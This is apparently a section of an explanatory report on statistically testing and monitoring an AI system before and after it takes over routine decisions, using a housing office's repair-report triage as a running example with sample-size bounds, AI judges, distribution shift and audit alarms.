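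The "expert evaluations" in this study began as an automatic grader's comparisons of the answers with the benchmark's own. An AI model then checked the grades against the financial reports, and a researcher settled the ambiguous cases. This review changed 45,275 of the 84,950 answers from incorrect to correct, and 190 the other way, so the share marked correct rose from 30% to 83%. The researchers had good reasons for many of the changes, since some benchmark answers were wrong. But no working financial experts made the evaluations, so the study doesn't show how often such experts would have accepted the answers. The researchers also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine, though a real organisation would have to deal with such questions.

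To isolate the effect of the margin, Cho and Sun ran a simulation that kept the automation rates fixed and changed only the error rates. They looked for the number of evaluations needed for a 90% chance of choosing a rule that automated at least 90% of tasks. With a tolerance of 10%, the method needed 600 evaluations when the margin was five points and 16,300 when it was one point. That is 27 times as many, close to the 25 times expected if the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

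In another simulation, every rule was safe, but one automated 90% of tasks and another slightly less. The number of evaluations needed to choose the better rule reliably rose from 300 to 5,100 as the gap between them shrank from five percentage points to one. An organisation needn't worry much about the larger number, because picking the wrong rule when the gap is one point means automating 89% of tasks instead of 90%.

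### Why extra AI output can't replace human verdicts

Cho and Sun prove that the inverse-square law for the number of human evaluations holds even if an organisation runs the AI many more times or chooses cleverly which answers to check.

In two hypothetical worlds, the AI gives the same answers to the same enormous set of tasks, with the same perfect scores. People would reject 4% of the answers in the good world and slightly more than 5% in the bad one. Running the AI another million times would produce identical output in both worlds, so it can't distinguish them. Only human verdicts can, and each verdict provides very little evidence, because 100 verdicts would contain about four rejections in the good world and five in the bad one. Careful selection doesn't help, because the unacceptable answers are scattered at random. The organisation also can't release only the answers that people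 have already approved, because these are a tiny part of the whole.

Suppose a method must approve a rule in the good world with probability at least 1 − η, and in the bad world with probability at most δ. If Δ is the margin, the proof shows that the method needs at least

n ≥ KL(1 − η, δ) / KL(α − Δ, α)

evaluations, where KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily verdicts can distinguish a rate of a from a rate of b. With a 5% tolerance, a margin of one point, δ = 5% and η = 10%, this is 2.376/0.00113, or about 2,100. The ordinary test needs 3,700, so even a perfect method could not save as much as half.

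Cho and Sun also give a formula for a number of evaluations that is certain to be enough, but it is far too cautious for planning. For the simulated case that needed 16,300 evaluations, the formula gives about 33 million.

### Using a second AI to save evaluations

The lower bound describes a worst case, in which the AI's output provides no information about the human verdicts. In practice, a second AI, such as an agreement predictor, can often predict those verdicts to some extent. The number of human evaluations this saves again depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and the verdicts.

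*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns this into a formula for planning a study. If n* human evaluations would be enough on their own, adding AI ratings can't reduce the number needed below n*(1 − ρ²). For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, adding 2,000 AI ratings reduces the number of human evaluations needed to 65, and no number of AI ratings could reduce it below 60. The housing office's agreement predictor had a correlation (ρ) of 0.62, so it could reduce 3,700 evaluations to about 2,300 at best.

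The saving is smaller still when the evaluating AI is no better at the task than the AI it checks. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for pass-or-fail scores, no method of correcting such an evaluator's verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Using a second AI as a judge can increase the human work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight AI models judge each other's answers, and corrected the counts for each judge's error rates. Only six of the 56 pairings on one set of questions, and none on another, needed fewer human labels than a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly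 correct, so a judge that accepted nearly everything could score well, like the always-routine AI.

Similar limits apply to a formal approval test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to measure a judge's error rates, then runs the test on a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. This approves more of the safe systems than a test using the human labels alone, but only if the judge is accurate enough.

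The first AI's own confidence scores offer a cheaper way to save some labels. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by confidence and sampled each band in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a random sample, which would need about a quarter more labels to match it. Taking equal numbers from every band raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to bands that contained few answers.

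### When evaluation pays for itself

Let E be the extra cost of an evaluation, n the number of evaluations, M the number of cases that arrive before the office has to test again, and r the automation rate. R is again the cost of a human review, C the cost of a disagreement and d the disagreement rate. If the office approves the handover, evaluation pays for itself when

n × E < M × r × (R − d × C).

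Suppose the AI's true disagreement rate is 4% and the office wants to hand over every report. A review costs $4 and a disagreement costs $60, so each automated report saves $1.60 on average, or $32,000 a month in total. If the 3,700 evaluations are all extra work at $4 each, they cost $14,800, which the office recovers in two weeks.

The extra cost may be much lower, because staff have to mark new reports until the handover anyway. For a busy permanent stream, the delay can then cost more than the marking. This office receives 3,700 reports in under six days, but a representative comparison should run for at least a month, which postpones $32,000 of savings.

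A one-off backlog is different, because every report that staff mark for the test is one fewer for the AI to handle. Suppose the backlog has 5,000 reports and the AI's disagreement rate is again 4%:

| Reports marked for the test | Chance of approval | Reports left | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 4,000 | $2,700 |
| 1,900 | 65% | 3,100 | $3,200 |
| 3,700 | 90% | 1,300 | $1,900 |

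The average saving is the chance of approval times the number of reports left times $1.60. It is highest when the test uses about 1,900 reports, even though the office then has a 35% chance of having to mark the whole backlog by hand. Choosing the test size this way doesn't weaken the protection against a bad AI, because the failure probability is still 5%. For a stream of 240,000 reports a year, which is 48 times the backlog, the same calculation gives a best test size of about 7,500 reports, only about four times as many.

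Marketing researchers have found a similar pattern. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a company that tries two versions of an advertisement on some customers and then uses the better one for everyone else. The most profitable number of customers for each version is

n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + ((3/4)(s/σ)²)²] − (3/4)(s/σ)²,

where N is the total number of customers, s is how much profit varies between customers, and σ is how much the company expects the average profit to vary between versions. If s/σ is 10, the best test has about 430 customers per version when N is 10,000, and about 930 when N is 40,000. So four times as many customers call for a test only about twice as large. But their rule simply picks whichever version looks better, however weak the evidence. That suits a company that cares only about average profit, but not a landlord that has promised its tenants a limit on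 mistakes.

If the organisation trains its own model for a backlog, the cost of training counts too. *Minimum Cost Active Labeling* (Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan, 2020) predicts the training set size that minimises the total cost of labelling and training. In some of its tests, that total was a sixth of the cost of having people label everything.

Making up for the time spent on evaluations would take longer with Cho and Sun's financial questions. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as doing the task, automating 24.17% of tasks makes up for the time spent on 5,000 evaluations only after about 20,700 further tasks, even if errors are ignored. With 2,500 evaluations, the average automation rate was 15%, and it would take about 16,700 further tasks.

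An organisation in this position may do better to improve the AI before testing it. If the housing office reduced its AI's disagreement rate from 4% to 3%, it would need 830 evaluations instead of 3,700 and would save $2.20 instead of $1.60 on each automated report.

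## When future cases differ from those that were measured

Suppose the housing office finishes its evaluations in June, hands the marking over to the AI system, and relies on those evaluations through the winter. All the limits and guarantees so far assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the measured ones, which may not stay true for that long. The office can correct for some kinds of change, but it can't detect others without new human decisions.

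### The assumption stated exactly

Let x stand for the contents of a report, h for the decision a member of staff would make on it, and m for the AI's decision. Distribution stability means that the triple (x, h, m) for each report, past or future, is an independent draw from the same probability distribution. The chance that m equals h is then the same for next month's reports as for the comparison sample.

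Some methods need only a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that every order of the past and future cases is equally probable. Photographs drawn one at a time from a fixed pile are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left. For the housing office, exchangeability roughly means that no statistical test could tell June's reports from January's if the dates were removed. The looser rule in *SCOPE* needs only exchangeability and the exact binomial limits need independence, but a hard winter would break both conditions.

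The agreement rate depends on two things:

A = Σ P(x) × P(m = h | x).

P(x) is the share of reports of kind x, P(m = h | x) is the chance of agreement on that kind, and the sum runs over all kinds. The rate can therefore change because the mix of reports changes, or because staff or the AI start to treat the same reports differently.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Effect on agreement | Visible without new human decisions? |
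|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | More long messages about several faults | Moves towards the rate on the kinds that become more common | Yes, in the reports |
| The share of each right answer | A cold spell makes more reports urgent | Moves towards the rate on the answer that becomes more common | Partly, in the AI's answers |
| The human standard | Staff apply new rules on damp | Usually falls | No |
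| The AI version or prompt | The supplier replaces the model | Rises or falls | Yes, by rerunning the AI on the old sample |

The first two often happen together, but they differ in what stays the same. When only the mix of reports changes (covariate shift), staff would still give any particular report the same answer as before. When only the share of each answer changes (label shift), urgent reports still look like earlier urgent reports, and routine ones like earlier routine ones.

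A change in the share of answers can do a lot of damage while agreement hardly moves. The three AIs compared earlier all agreed with staff on 95% of reports when 5% were urgent. Suppose the urgent share rises to 20%, and each AI handles each type of report as well as before:

| AI | Agreement at 20% urgent | Cost of disagreements per report, at 5% urgent | At 20% urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always routine | 80.0% | $25.00 | $100.00 |
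| Even-handed | 87.9% | $13.25 | $50.63 |
| Cautious | 94.2% | $3.85 | $11.14 |

The cautious AI's agreement falls by less than one point, but the cost of its disagreements nearly triples because it now misses four times as many urgent reports. Those disagreements cost an average of $11.14 per report, while a review costs $4, so the office should take the work back from the AI.

A change in the standard staff use to judge reports doesn't show up in the reports or the AI's answers. If a new rule makes 4% of reports urgent instead of routine and the AI keeps marking them routine, agreement falls from 95% to about 91%. The office will know about an announced rule, such as the extension of Awaab's Law to excess cold, but staff can also become stricter gradually without anyone deciding they should.

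Old decisions can quickly become a poor standard. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of labelled coding transcripts at PayPal. Two AI judges relabelled 500 of the transcripts and agreed with each other on 376, but their shared label matched the stored one on only 101 of those 376 (26.9%). The stored labels had also come mostly from AI judges, and the researchers attribute the mismatch to changes in models, instructions and categories. An office that rewrites its guidance every year could have the same problem with human decisions.

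Agreement can also fall unnoticed when neither the staff's standard nor the AI has changed. A message saying that the heating stopped this morning may be routine in June and urgent in January. If staff take the weather into account and the AI sees only the text, staff may decide the same message differently in January than in June, while the AI has no new information to act on. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines such changes, in variables that a language model can't recover from the text, and points out that established methods account only for changes that appear in the text. In this example, the office could give the AI the date and the temperature.

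A new AI version is the easiest change to check, because the office still has the staff's old decisions. It can run the new version on the same 400 reports and repeat the whole calculation. It should also choose the confidence threshold again, since a score of 0.98 may correspond to a different rate of agreement in the new version. As with rewritten instructions, if the office picks the best of several versions, it needs to do a final test of that version on fresh reports.

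The check should also test each kind of case separately. Weng and colleagues retrained a small model after removing some financial examples from its training data and making several other changes. Its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 73.0% on a set of hard questions but fell from 71.7% to 48.7% on judging the sentiment of financial texts. They also note that the latest version of a hosted model can change without its users doing anything, so the office should ask its supplier for a fixed version.

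### Reweighting for a new mix

When only the mix changes, the office can recalculate the agreement rate from its old sample. Suppose the AI agrees with staff on 98% of simple reports and 80% of complex ones. In June, 80% of reports are simple, so overall agreement is

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 80% = 94.4%.

In January, half the reports are complex, and the rate falls to

0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 80% = 89%.

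At $4 a review and $60 a disagreement, a saving of $12,800 a month has become a loss of $52,000, even though the AI is no worse at either kind of report. The office can predict this by counting how many of January's reports are complex, without any new human decisions.

Now suppose that January's complex reports are also harder than June's, perhaps because many involve a burst pipe near electrical wiring, and agreement on them falls to 65%:

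| Month | Complex reports | Agreement on complex reports | True overall agreement | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20% | 80% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| January, only the mix changes | 50% | 80% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| January, complex reports also harder | 50% | 65% | 81.5% | 89.0% |

The reweighted estimate is the same in both versions of January because the office still uses June's 80% for complex reports. In the second version, the true loss is $142,000 a month, so the reweighted estimate is $90,000 too low.

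The general method is importance weighting:

Â = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × aᵢ, where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

As before, aᵢ is 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement. The calculation is similar to the earlier weighting for unequal chances of selection, but the office must now estimate the weights by comparing old and new reports.

Suppose June's sample had 500 reports, with 392 agreements on 400 simple reports and 80 agreements on 100 complex ones. Each simple report gets a weight of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and each complex one a weight of 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The weighted agreements add up to 245 + 200 = 445, which is 89% of 500.

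Importance weighting requires overlap, which means every kind of future case must also occur in the old data. If June's sample had no electrical reports, the office should leave those reports to staff or collect a sample of them before automating them.

Even with overlap, large weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 500² / 781.25 = 320, so weighting reduces precision about as much as losing 180 of the 500 reports would. If only 10 of June's 500 reports had been complex, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be about 39. Half the estimate would then depend on those 10 reports, and one more disagreement among them would lower it by five percentage points.

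Dividing reports into finer categories can make the assumption more realistic. If the office had separated reports about water near wiring from other complex ones, it might have predicted most of the fall to 81.5%. But each category then contains fewer old reports, and some will have none. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a compromise that estimates the weights only for groups that matter to the model's errors, not for every feature of the data.

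That paper also considers population changes that coincide with faults in the data. For example, a new web form might cut off the ends of long messages. The office would see more short reports and give more weight to June's, on which the AI did well. But January's short reports would include complex ones with half the text missing.

### Why the same evidence can support two predictions

If the share of each human decision changes instead of the mix of cases, the weights become P_new(h)/P_old(h), the new share of decision h divided by its old share. Nobody has made the new decisions yet, but the office can estimate their shares from the AI's answers, using the same algebra as the adjusted count.

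In June, the cautious AI marked 36 of 400 reports urgent, or 9%. Staff agreed with the AI on 18 of those 36 and on 362 of the 364 it marked routine. In January, the AI marks 21.8% of reports urgent. The office could interpret this increase in two ways.

If there are more real emergencies but urgent and routine reports each look the same as before, the AI still catches 90% of urgent reports and wrongly marks 4.7% of routine ones as urgent. It marks 21.8% of all reports as urgent, so the true urgent share is (21.8 − 4.7)/(90 − 4.7) = 20%, and agreement is 94.2%.

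If instead tenants are sending more reports of the kinds that the AI marks urgent, and staff would judge each kind as they did in June, they will still agree with only half of the AI's urgent markings. Agreement is then

21.8% × 0.5 + 78.2% × 362/364 = 88.7%.

The first figure is above the usual break-even point of 93.3% and the second is well below it, but the reports and the AI's answers are consistent with both. If staff marked 200 of January's reports, they could probably tell which explanation is right, because they would find about 40 urgent reports under the first and 23 under the second.

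*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an organisation can work out an arbitrary AI's accuracy on new cases only if the organisation's assumptions leave exactly one possibility for how people would decide those cases. This holds even if the organisation knows everything about the old cases, including the human decisions, and has unlimited new cases without human decisions.

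The reason is that if two possibilities remain, people answer some kind of case differently in each. An AI that follows the first possibility would score well if that one is true and worse if the second is. The organisation has the same data either way, so it cannot calculate which score is right. (Cho and Sun's lower bound also compares two indistinguishable worlds, but there the organisation can collect more human verdicts.) Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible AI for the new cases, because both require knowing how people would decide them.

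So no method can work for every kind of change. A method that is right when the mix of cases changes will be wrong when the share of each answer changes, and vice versa. Methods that use only unlabelled cases can still be useful if the changes that happen in practice tend to fit their assumptions.

### Estimating agreement from confidence

The simplest such method averages the AI's confidence scores on the new cases, but the scores are often too high. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which replaces the average with a count:

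1. On the old cases, find the score t such that the share of cases below t equals the known disagreement rate.
2. On the new cases, count the share that scores below t. This is the predicted disagreement rate.

The housing office's AI disagreed with staff on 20 of 400 reports. If exactly 20 reports scored below 0.90, then the threshold t is 0.90. If 11% of January's reports score below 0.90, the office predicts 89% agreement. The 20 low-scoring reports don't have to be the ones on which the AI and staff disagreed, since only the totals must match. The office assumes the totals will still match in January.

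Garg and colleagues tested the method mostly on images, with two collections of text. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, after they had calibrated the confidence scores on the old data:

| New data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Pictures of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
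| Pictures of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The method usually did much better than earlier ones, but its errors were large when the new pictures showed kinds of things absent from training. This is a problem for an office that expects new kinds of hazards. Even a two-point error would matter, because the office's 95% is less than two points above its break-even rate.

A single threshold can also mislead when one answer is rare, as "urgent" is. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that image models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They therefore calibrate confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate measures such as the share of a rare class that the model catches. Combining this with an average over several kinds of confidence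 score reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The housing office would need separate estimates for urgent and routine reports, since missed urgent reports cause most of the harm.

### Estimating agreement by comparing several models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares several models, two at a time, instead of using one model's confidence. It counts how often the two models give the same answer, which requires no human decisions.

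Earlier researchers had plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar images against their accuracy on changed ones. For many collections the points lay close to a straight line, after a rescaling with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Baek and colleagues made the same plot for how often pairs of models matched each other, and found nearly the same line. The pairs therefore reveal the line for accuracy without any labels on the new images:

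Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Suppose the office runs several models on its June and January reports, and the pairs give a = 0.9 and b = −0.2. Its own AI agreed with staff on 95% of reports in June, which the probit function converts to 1.645. The formula gives 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.28, which converts back to a predicted agreement of 90% in January.

The better version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight collections where the line held. On two collections where it didn't hold, which contained pictures of cancer tissue and of wild animals, the errors were about five points, compared with about 12 for average thresholded confidence. Users can check for the line without labels. If the pairs of models are scattered rather than close to a line, the estimate is probably unreliable.

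The line is an observed pattern, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that it always holds. In their tests, the two lines matched only for neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as today's language models. An office that compares several such models should consider whether they share weaknesses. If they all misread reports from one translation app in the same way, they will agree perfectly with one another on reports where they all disagree with staff.

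Neither this method nor average thresholded confidence can detect a change in the standard humans apply. Both use only the new reports and the models' output, so they would predict the same agreement for the same reports before and after a rule change.

### Tests on language models

More recent tests on language models are less encouraging. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how often a model will turn a question into the right database query. Average thresholded confidence was off by an average of 17.7 points for five open models and 17.9 for a group that included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It consistently overestimated accuracy.

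These figures may overstate the errors. Pham and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they had only text output from the second group, without the confidence scores that average thresholded confidence normally needs. They also measured an error of 17.5 points on images, far above most of what Garg and colleagues found, so the changes they tested may have been more severe. Writing a database query is also very different from choosing between "urgent" and "routine".

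Their own method learns from a pool of other models whose accuracy on many datasets is already known. It predicts accuracy from how much the new data differ from the old. The average error was 3.7 points for the open models and 4.7 for the second group. This could help someone choose between a good model and a bad one, but the housing office can't decide whether to automate based on a prediction of 95% that may well be off by four points. The method also needs some labelled datasets to adapt to each new model.

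A prediction can be useful even if it only puts groups in the right order. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted a second model to predict where a first one would be wrong, much like an agreement predictor. They used these predictions to rank 15 American cities by how accurately the first model would recognise offensive tweets from each. Rankings from the best predictor, Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

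On Amazon reviews in 15 product categories, the same predictor scored −0.015, and the best one scored 0.392. True accuracy varied less across the categories than across the cities, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.8 points, so small errors could change the ranking. A housing office might use such a ranking to decide which neighbourhood's reports to check first, but not to approve a handover.

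Some confidence scores stay fairly accurate on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to calibrate scores without labelled answers. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own probabilities. The paper notes that the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold after such a change. A variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the model's own probabilities on new kinds of maths problem, so good calibration on familiar cases is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

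### Decision models on unfamiliar cases

Decision models are language models adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They suit work like the housing office's, and several developers now report how much they can automate. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, compared two such models with Jev, a commercial one, and with five general language models. He sorted 10,238 answers by confidence and found the largest share that each system could automate while those answers stayed at least 95% or 90% correct:

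| System | Automated at 95% accuracy | Automated at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C | 76% | 93% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C | 69% | 90% |
| Jev | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 71% |
| Three other general models | 0% | 0% |

The zeros partly reflect how Jothi obtained the scores. He asked the general models to write down their probabilities, and they gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. Fewer than 95% of those answers were correct, and no threshold can separate answers with equal scores. The general models might have done better if he had read their probabilities directly, as he did for Beveridge-Pro-C.

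More than half of the 10,238 answers concerned documents that Jothi's own software had generated, with formats and templates that did not occur in training. The 76% is therefore a reasonable guide to similar documents, but an organisation with different ones can't rely on it. Beveridge-Pro-C's results on customer support requests, a subject outside its training, illustrate the risk:

| Test | Answers with a score of at least 0.8 | Accuracy of those answers |
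|---|---|---|
| Generated business documents | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Customer support requests | 98.8% | 88.3% |

An organisation that chose a threshold of 0.8 because it gave 95% accuracy on the documents would have had more than twice the error rate on the support requests. It would also have automated a larger share of the requests, so a manager who watched only the automation rate would have thought the AI was doing better.

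Average thresholded confidence would have failed here too. Beveridge-Pro-C was right on 91.9% of all the document questions, so t would be the score that 91.9% of those answers reach, which is slightly below 0.8. At least 98.8% of its answers to the support requests score above t, so the method would predict an accuracy of at least 98.8%, but the actual accuracy was 88.0%.

The subject alone doesn't explain the failure. On the same support requests, Beveridge-Large-C gave 72.6% of its answers a score of at least 0.8, and 95.0% of those were correct. On another test its scores were too low. Only 14.0% of its answers reached 0.8, although 75.8% of all its answers were correct. Scores that are too low would reduce an organisation's savings, but they wouldn't lead it to automate more mistakes.

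Weng and colleagues found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases with decision models they patterned on Jev. Their two-billion-parameter model was wrong on 4.2% of decisions it made with at least 0.9 confidence, but up to 31% of the test questions came from the same templates as its training data. On four outside question sets, the error rate at the same confidence threshold was 7.7%. They warn that even the low error rates were measured on benchmark questions, "not on any deployment distribution", and advise organisations to remeasure calibration on their own cases.

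How many new human decisions this takes depends on how precise the answer must be. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models on the same questions in 14 languages. For each model they set the threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English, then applied it to the other languages:

| Language | Change in accuracy on all answers | Change in average confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
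|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so an organisation that used confidence to predict the loss of accuracy would have underestimated it by about half. In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%, while the share of answers above the threshold fell only from 85% to 80%.

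An office that tests its AI on English reports translated into Tamil by a language model could underestimate how much accuracy the AI will lose on reports written in Tamil. On one reading test, models lost 15.3 points of accuracy when a human translated the questions into Tamil, but only 6.2 points when a language model translated the same questions. Du and colleagues suggest that AI translations stay closer to the English, which makes them easier for these models. Reports that tenants wrote in Tamil would be a better test.

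The share of cases above the threshold can also vary while errors stay low. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applied an English threshold to requests in 51 languages. The threshold accepted 76% of requests in Turkish and 67% in Tamil, with error rates of 2% and 4%. Speakers of some languages would therefore wait longer for a person, but the AI wouldn't make many more mistakes on their requests.

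Du and colleagues also measured how many labelled cases it takes to correct a threshold. Average accuracy on separate test questions rose to 93.7% with 50 cases in each language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. A guarantee for any one language would take more cases. Restoring 95% accuracy also reduced automation. The share of answers above the threshold fell to 73% on average and to 60% in Tamil, because the models had also become worse at giving their wrong answers lower scores than their right ones.

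## Checking agreement after the handover

Suppose the housing office lets the AI decide every report that scores at least 0.98, about 15,500 a month. Staff stop marking those reports, so the office gets no new evidence of whether they would have agreed with the AI, and the evidence that justified the handover gets older.

Staff still mark the other 4,500 reports a month, but these are a poor guide to the automated ones. In the comparison sample, the AI agreed with staff on 77 of the 90 reports that scored below 0.98 (86%) and on 303 of the 310 that scored higher (98%). If the AI began to misread messages from one translation app with full confidence, agreement on the reports staff mark could stay at 86% while agreement on the automated ones fell.

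### Auditing a random sample

The office can use an audit sample to keep measuring agreement. The office's software picks some of the automated reports at random, and staff mark them without seeing the AI's answers, as in the original comparison. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses machine learning to code descriptions of workplace injuries, gives similar advice in its slides: "Hold back a sample of cases and continually reassess".

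Suppose the office audits 200 reports a week, about 6% of those the AI decides. At $4 per report, the audit costs about $3,500 a month. If the AI agrees with staff on 97% of automated reports, automation saves about $34,000 a month, so the audit costs roughly a tenth of that.

The office may want to audit more of the reports where a mistake would be serious, such as messages about gas or wiring that the AI marked routine. It must then weight the results to account for each report's chance of selection. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records, with at least two from each of 41 categories. Seven of the 122 exclusions (5.7%) were wrong, but small categories were over-represented, and weighting lowered the estimate to 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. To avoid having to weight the weekly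 count, the office should keep its 200 random reports and add the high-risk ones as a separate sample.

### Setting the alarm

At 97% agreement, a weekly sample of 200 should contain about six disagreements. If agreement falls to 94%, which is outside the 5% tolerance, it should contain about 12. Both counts vary by chance, so the office has to choose the number at which it will act. The binomial model gives the chance of an alarm at each setting:

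| Disagreements that trigger the alarm | Weekly chance of an alarm at 97% agreement | At 94% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.0% | 85% |
| 11 | 4.0% | 66% |
| 13 | 0.8% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 22% |

With the alarm set at 11, the office would notice a fall to 94% after a week and a half on average, and within three weeks 96% of the time. In a week and a half, the AI would produce about 160 more disagreements than at its old rate. But a 4% chance of a false alarm each week adds up to about two a year, and an 88% chance of at least one. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously.

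### Adding up evidence over many weeks

A weekly count doesn't include earlier weeks. Ten disagreements a week for two months would never trigger an alarm set at 11, even though such a run would be almost impossible if the agreement rate were 97%.

The office can combine the weekly results using a bet like the one behind confidence sequences. This time the gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the AI disagrees with staff on at most 3% of automated reports. She sets her bets as if the rate were 6%, so each disagreement doubles her money and each agreement multiplies it by 0.94/0.97 = 0.969. If the claim is true, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is again at most 1 in 20.

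But she loses steadily while the AI does well. After ten weeks at 97% agreement, she would typically have a few billionths of a dollar. If agreement then fell to 94%, she would need about nine more weeks to reach $20. The office can avoid this delay by adding a new gambler with $1 every week and raising the alarm when any gambler reaches $1,040. Each has at most a 1 in 1,040 chance of causing a false alarm, so the 52 who start in a year together have at most a 5% chance.

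| Method | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait after a fall to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly count, alarm at 11 | 88% | 1.5 weeks |
| Weekly count, alarm at 15 | 6% | 4.5 weeks |
| A new bet every week, alarm at $1,040 | At most 5% | About 3 weeks |

Ten disagreements a week would trigger the betting alarm in the eighth week. Larger drops in agreement trigger it sooner, and a drop to 90% would usually trigger it within a week. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when errors rise more.

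Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a version that doesn't require a guess at the new rate:

1. Before the handover, calculate an upper limit on the error rate from held-out cases.
2. After each newly checked case, calculate a lower limit on the current error rate, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise the alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen allowance.

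The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 held-out cases put the upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate, and the allowance added another five points. A threshold that high would be far too lenient for the housing office. But the method also works with a fixed threshold, so the office could raise the alarm when the lower limit on disagreement rises above its 5% tolerance.

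As with other confidence sequences, the lower limit covers only the average rate so far, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. For example, forty weeks at 3% followed by ten at 6% average only 3.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm. With δ = 5%, that is only 20 cases, so the office would need a much smaller δ.

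A second AI can make these limits tighter. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to combine each period's human labels with a larger number of labels from the second AI. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second AI is inaccurate, but each period still needs some human labels.

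### Watching inputs and confidence scores

The office can see every report and confidence score without extra work, but monitoring only those is not enough to show whether agreement has fallen. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example. A model that predicted income from US census survey data had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based on the size of the difference in inputs would have treated the two places alike.

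How harmful a change looks to people isn't a good guide either. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digit looked the least harmful to them, but it was the only distortion that consistently caused a significant rise in errors.

Confidence scores can also mislead on unfamiliar cases, as explained in the previous section. When staff adopt a stricter standard, the reports and the scores may both stay the same.

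Cao instead uses changes in the inputs to decide when to collect more human labels, and raises an alarm only on the basis of those labels. This matters most when audits are sparse. Cao proves that a rule which chooses cases to check from past audit results alone has a worst-case delay of at least roughly

ln A / KL(r, τ) + 1/b

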